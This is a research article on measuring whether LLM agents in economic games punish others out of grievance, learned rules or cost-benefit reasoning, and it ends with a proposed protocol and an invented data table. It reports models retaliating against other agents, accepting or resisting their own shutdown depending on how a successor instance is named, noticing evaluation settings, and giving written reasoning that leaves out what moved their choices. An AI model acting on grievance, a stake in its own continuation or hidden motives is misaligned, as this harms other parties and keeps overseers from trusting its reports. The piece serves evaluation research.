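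Changing a single word in a prompt can change how current models behave. *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (Perrault and Wilder, 2026) tested GPT Sol 5.6, GLM 5.3 and Claude Fable 5.1 in a simulated world where agents earn credits to pay their own running costs and shut down permanently if their balance falls below zero. GPT often accepted its own shutdown if this gave 10,000 credits to another instance described in the prompt as its "continuation", but almost never if that instance was described as a "fork". The rest of the description was identical.

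Perrault and Wilder conclude that GPT cares about instances it regards as close to itself, but a learned association with the word "continuation" would produce the same result. Testing several more synonyms would help distinguish these explanations, since concern for close instances should persist with most of them.

Teo tried four names for the same sanction on the Qwen 2.5 models: punishment, deduction, fee and points. In every version, a point cost 1 token and removed 3, so the price was 1/3. No name consistently raised or lowered contributions. At 7 billion parameters, for example, agents contributed 16.03 tokens in the final round under "fee" and 12.57 under "punishment", but at 32 billion they contributed 5.49 under "fee" and 7.98 under "punishment".

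These figures are for contributions, though, and Teo does not report how much the agents punished under each name. Teo does mention that their choice of targets shifted substantially with the wording, which is some sign that they respond to cues, but considers the targeting results unstable and in need of replication.

### Changing who did what to whom

An experimenter can test for a grievance by changing the past while keeping the current situation the same. Jain and Kumar (2026) did this in *LUDOBENCH* with the board game Ludo, in which players race their pieces home and can send an opponent's piece back to the start. They gave six models the same board with two histories. One history was neutral. In the other, an opponent had recently captured one of the model's pieces, in some versions despite having a safer move.

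Qwen-Plus chose a different move in 33 per cent of the pairs and DeepSeek-Chat in 20 per cent. The other four models did so in 6 per cent or fewer. These figures include changes that did not hurt the opponent. Two of the stable models, Llama-4-Scout and Gemma-3, made the retaliatory move 81 to 88 per cent of the time with either history, perhaps because it was often a good move anyway.

The comparison also doesn't show whether the model is acting on a grievance or following a rule that any story of wrongdoing would trigger. A third history in which the same opponent captured somebody else's piece in the same way would help. The rule would still apply, but the model itself would not have been wronged.

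Repeated games raise a similar problem, because the record of past offences makes the prompt longer. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had seven models play four games for up to 500 rounds. Cooperation often fell when agents could see more of the past. In a game about trust, Gemma-3 cooperated 51 per cent of the time when it saw two earlier rounds and 10 per cent when it saw 80. The researchers then kept the record at 80 rounds but replaced 78 of them with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models tested this way, so the recorded offences had caused much of the fall.

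The agents may not have been vengeful, since refusing to cooperate protects an agent from further losses, whereas punishing requires it to give up something extra. With a longer record, the models' written reasoning contained words such as "betray" and "risk" about as often, but fewer words about trust and cooperation. That fits growing pessimism better than growing anger. Replacing the record would still suit a punishment experiment, which could change the target's past while keeping its latest offence the same.

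Teo's finding that Qwen agents did not retaliate is weaker evidence against a grievance than it seems. The correlation between the punishment an agent received in one round and the punishment it gave in the next was between −0.13 and +0.12. But the punishment prompt printed in the paper lists only each player's contribution in the current round, not any punishment the agent has received, and the rules hide who punished whom. An agent that sees only this text has no information that it was punished, and so no reason to retaliate.

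The same experiment gives limited support for a learned rule. Teo argues that the models that punished high contributors did so by reflex, because the pattern was already present in round 1. The 1.5- and 14-billion-parameter models fit this account. But the 7-billion-parameter model punished low contributors more in round 1 and high contributors more over the whole game, so a single fixed reflex cannot explain its choices.

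### Looking for a deterrent

An agent that punishes to deter should stop when the offender reforms. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) describes what looks like such a case. Two players each chose a number, and a high number counted as defection. When the experimenters forced one player's number up to 5.625, the other agent replied with 5.0. When they then lowered the first player's number to 2.5, the agent lowered its own to 3.75.

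Most of the apparent retaliation may have been self-interest. Under the paper's profit formula, the most profitable reply to 5.625 was (15 − 5.625) ÷ 2, or about 4.69, so only the last 0.31 of the agent's choice reduced its profit. Its forgiveness is clearer, because the most profitable reply to 2.5 would have been 6.25. An agent with an unlimited grievance would not have lowered its choice so soon. But an agent that had learned to copy the other player's last move would also produce this pattern.

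Telling agents that they will not meet again is an imperfect test, because a model can respond to the description of a game without working out what follows from it. Teo's largest instruction-tuned model contributed 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when the game had no fixed end than when it had ten rounds, but in almost every test it contributed its usual amount in a round labelled as the last. An agent like this might punish less in a prompt about strangers simply because such prompts elicit a different way of playing. A better test keeps the description of the game the same and changes only whether the current round is the last.

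Making choices public is another way to test whether an agent punishes to deter. Perrault and Wilder told agents either that the other agent would not be informed of their choice or that future partners would see a record of their choices. GPT and GLM became more generous when their choices were public, so the manipulation works on at least two current models, but Claude Fable hardly changed. In a punishment experiment, publicity should lead an agent that wants a reputation for hitting back to punish more, though it could also affect one that merely wants to look principled.

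### A fixed rule or a feeling?

Liu and colleagues found that models punished more when the prompt asked about their feelings. They conclude that the choices may come from an emotional state "rather than a fixed rule-based policy". But they also call the models' behaviour a near all-or-none policy and suggest that models default to a learned rule, "punish unfairness".

Both descriptions can be right only if the rule depends on context. A question about feelings changes the wording of the prompt but not the payoffs, so a rule triggered by cues could respond to it. The experiment is therefore evidence against a rule that works the same way in every prompt, but not against a learned link between talk of anger and punishment. Liu and colleagues argue that their manipulation rules out patterns inherited from the training text, but that text presumably contains many stories in which angry people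 punish, and a question about feelings might lead the model to reproduce that pattern.

DeepSeek-V3 largely ignored the cost, as a model following a fixed rule would, whereas Liu and colleagues describe o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 as more sensitive to cost and less all-or-none than the earlier models. Because the game allowed only all-or-nothing punishment, the results can't show whether a model would have chosen to do a moderate amount of damage.

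A fairer test would also give models the arithmetic problems that served as a control task for people. Researchers could also ask the model how fair the division was, or how it felt about an unrelated event. If only feelings about this divider raised punishment, the emotional explanation would be more plausible. Liu and colleagues also propose looking inside the models for activity related to emotion, which could provide evidence that behaviour alone cannot.

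### Tests of consistency

GARP, the test of whether choices fit a stable ranking, does not distinguish a script from a grievance or an ignored price. An agent that always removes 12 units passes, because its choices fit a ranking that puts those 12 units first and money second. An agent that spends everything it has on damage passes too. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) explains that consistency does not restrict what an agent wants, and that a perfectly consistent model can have terrible aims.

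A failure is more informative because it can show that an agent is not using the price. When Chen and colleagues restated the prices for GPT-3.5, they had to shrink the budgets by an average of 30 per cent to remove the contradictions from its choices between itself and another player, compared with 0.3 per cent with the original wording.

Andrews recommends keeping the model in one role throughout a batch of choices, because its choices as a shopper need not match its choices as an investor. Andrews also cites Wen (2025), who found that expert personas made models considerably less consistent, so anyone testing a model for a flat curve should run it both with and without a persona. Longer reasoning made models more consistent in work by Tak and colleagues (2026), which Andrews also cites.

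In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) asked twelve models to choose between investments and accepted only a one-letter answer. Every model reliably preferred an investment with a higher return and less risk, and circular rankings were rare. But when the two options were identical, most models strongly favoured one position in the list. Adding an obviously inferior third option also changed how strongly they preferred one of the original two.

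Such biases matter most when a model is nearly indifferent, which in a punishment experiment means near its cut-off price. Buchanan and Foster presented each pair of options in both orders and took half the difference between the two results, which cancels a constant preference for one position. But the models had to answer with one letter and no written reasoning, so models that reason first may behave differently. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that such results vary with the prompt, the model, its version and the subject of the choice.

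### Do models mention what moves them?

A model's written reasoning is an unreliable guide to whether the cost mattered, whether or not it mentions the cost. Perrault and Wilder measured how much of the change in choices between two conditions came from answers whose reasoning named the relevant motive. For GLM, whose full reasoning they could read, most of the change usually came from such answers. For GPT, they had only summaries, which showed almost no trace of several clear changes in behaviour.

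They studied reputation and disapproval of the other agent, but the same calculation would work for the cost of punishing. Suppose a model's punishment falls from 90 to 40 per cent when the price rises. If answers that mention the cost account for only 10 of those 50 points, most of the response to price is missing from the written reasoning. Counting words about cost, as Liu and colleagues did for DeepSeek-R1, cannot show this because a model can mention a cost and then ignore it.

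Asking for reasons can also change the choice. In one of the games in *The Memory Curse*, Llama-3.3, given a record of 80 rounds, always cooperated when it gave only its decision, but did so 7 per cent of the time when it had to reason in writing first. Experimenters should therefore collect choices both with and without written reasoning.

### How to run the measurement

The procedure below combines the designs used for people with the precautions that models need.

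1. Write about 20 short scenarios in which a target free rides by the same amount. Write further versions with a milder and a worse offence, and use every price with every version, so that price and provocation do not move together.
2. Offer punishment at prices of 0, 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and 8, in random order. Give the agent enough money to pay the highest price. Start a new conversation for each decision, so that one choice cannot influence the next.
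3. Vary the cost and the damage separately, as Egas and Riedl did, to catch an agent that looks at only one of the two numbers.
4. Ask what each player would have left after each choice. Put this question to separate copies of the agent, because asking it just before the decision could draw attention to the price.
5. Check that the agent cares about the credits at all. Offer it more credits or fewer with nothing else at stake, then let it buy something other than punishment, such as help for another player, at the same eight prices.
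6. Repeat everything with the options in the opposite order and with at least two other wordings. Then change the target's history, earlier punishment by others, the chance of meeting again and the budget, one at a time.
7. Count refusals and unreadable answers separately from decisions not to punish.

Step 5 addresses the possibility that the agent treats the money as pretend. Perrault and Wilder's models consistently preferred more credits to fewer, but would give up some to get the kinds of task they preferred. Tasks could therefore serve as a second currency. The researchers also suggest training a model to value a fictitious currency.

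The models' answers sometimes mention that a situation looks artificial. This happened in 19 per cent of GLM's ordinary trials, 4 per cent of Claude Fable's and almost none of GPT's. But even when the prompt told GLM that it was in an evaluation, only 46 per cent of its answers mentioned this, so the absence of such a remark does not prove that a model took the situation to be real.

Step 7 matters because Teo's program recorded a zero whenever it could not read an answer. Teo notes that this understates total punishment but expects little effect on the other results. But random false zeros would also pull the estimates of targeting and retaliation towards zero. If unreadable answers were more common at some prices than at others, they could create a slope where none exists. Refusals can be just as damaging. In one of Perrault and Wilder's conditions, Claude Fable refused 43 of 48 requests,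 leaving five answers to analyse.

### Estimating the curve

For prices above zero, a logistic regression can estimate how the chance of punishing depends on the price and the offence:

log odds of punishing = a + b × ln(price) + c × provocation + d × ln(price) × provocation

The odds are the chance of punishing divided by the chance of not punishing. If provocation is measured from its average, *b* is the response to price for an average offence. The last term allows this response to vary with the offence. When *b* is negative, a positive *d* means price matters less the worse the target has behaved.

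The logarithm of zero does not exist, so free punishment needs its own equation:

log odds of punishing when free = e + f × provocation

An agent that does not punish even when punishment is free has a flat demand curve because it has no demand for punishment. An agent that punishes everyone when punishment is free, including generous contributors, may have misunderstood the game or may enjoy doing damage.

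Because models answer with some randomness, the most useful cut-off is the price at which the agent punishes half the time. For an average offence, this is:

cut-off price = exp(−a ÷ b)

If it lies above the highest price tested, the researcher should report only that it is above that price. The estimates also give an elasticity. When each punishment does a fixed amount of damage, the elasticity for an average offence is:

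elasticity = b × (1 − share of decisions to punish)

An agent with a *b* of −1 that punishes 98 per cent of the time has an elasticity of only −0.02, so a study that reported the elasticity alone would make the agent seem indifferent to the price.

The regression can't give a finite estimate for an agent that always punishes, because the agent's odds of punishing are infinite. Liu and colleagues' coefficient of 18.33 for DeepSeek-V3 implies odds about 90 million times those of people, which mainly shows that V3 almost never varied its choice. For such an agent, the raw percentage of punishment at each price is more informative.

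A study of several models should also report how many have flat curves. It could call a curve flat only if the data rule out a fall of more than, say, 10 percentage points between the lowest and highest positive prices. A statistically insignificant slope does not establish that a curve is flat, as Carpenter's principled punishers showed. The study should count curves that are flat near 100 per cent separately from those that are flat near zero.

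Asking a model the same question 50 times is more like questioning one person 50 times than questioning 50 people. If a model always gives the same answer to a given scenario, 50 answers to each of 20 scenarios provide only as much information as 20 answers, not 1,000. The margins of error should therefore come from differences between scenarios. Giving the model 1,017 personas, as Liu and colleagues did, adds some variety but still tests only one model.

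### Three invented agents

This table uses invented data to show the percentage of decisions in which each agent punished. Each agent has 60 credits and can remove 6 from a free rider, so punishment costs 1.5 credits at a price of 0.25 and 48 at a price of 8.

| Agent and version | Free | 0.25 | 1 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, standard version | 96 | 89 | 50 | 11 | 4 |
| A, no moral words | 95 | 88 | 49 | 11 | 4 |
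| A, final balances spelled out | 96 | 90 | 50 | 10 | 4 |
| A, target harmed someone else | 93 | 80 | 33 | 6 | 2 |
| B, standard version | 97 | 96 | 97 | 96 | 97 |
| B, no moral words | 12 | 11 | 12 | 10 | 11 |
| B, final balances spelled out | 97 | 97 | 96 | 96 | 97 |
| B, target harmed someone else | 96 | 97 | 96 | 97 | 96 |
| C, standard version | 99 | 98 | 99 | 98 | 98 |
| C, no moral words | 98 | 98 | 98 | 99 | 98 |
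| C, final balances spelled out | 99 | 98 | 98 | 98 | 97 |
| C, target harmed someone else | 70 | 54 | 18 | 4 | 2 |

Agent A responds to the price. In the standard version, its *b* is about −1.5 and its cut-off price is 1. At that price it punishes half the time, so its elasticity is −1.5 × 0.5 = −0.75. When the target has harmed someone else, the cut-off price falls to about 0.6, but *b* stays the same.

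Agent B seems to follow a learned rule. Removing words such as "unfair" and "punish" nearly stops its punishment at every price, including zero. If B had merely overlooked the price, it should have punished less at higher prices once the final balances were spelled out, but it did not. B also treats a stranger's injury just like its own.

Agent C ignores the price only when the target has harmed it. When the target has harmed someone else, C's *b* is about −1.2 and its cut-off price is just under 0.3, so C can read and use the price. This pattern suggests a grievance, but C might also be defending itself against a player it expects to meet again, or following a rule about retaliation.

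If C still punishes in an anonymous final round, even after others have taken more from the target than the target gained, it is unlikely to be punishing as a calculated deterrent. The experimenter can then set the price at 2 credits per credit removed, let the agents choose how much to remove, and raise the budget from 60 credits to 600. If B removes 6 credits both times while C removes 30 and then 300, C is spending its whole budget to hurt one player, as we would expect if its grievance had no limit. If C instead stops at 40 when it could afford 300, its grievance has a limit, which the yes-or-no choices in the table were too small to detect.
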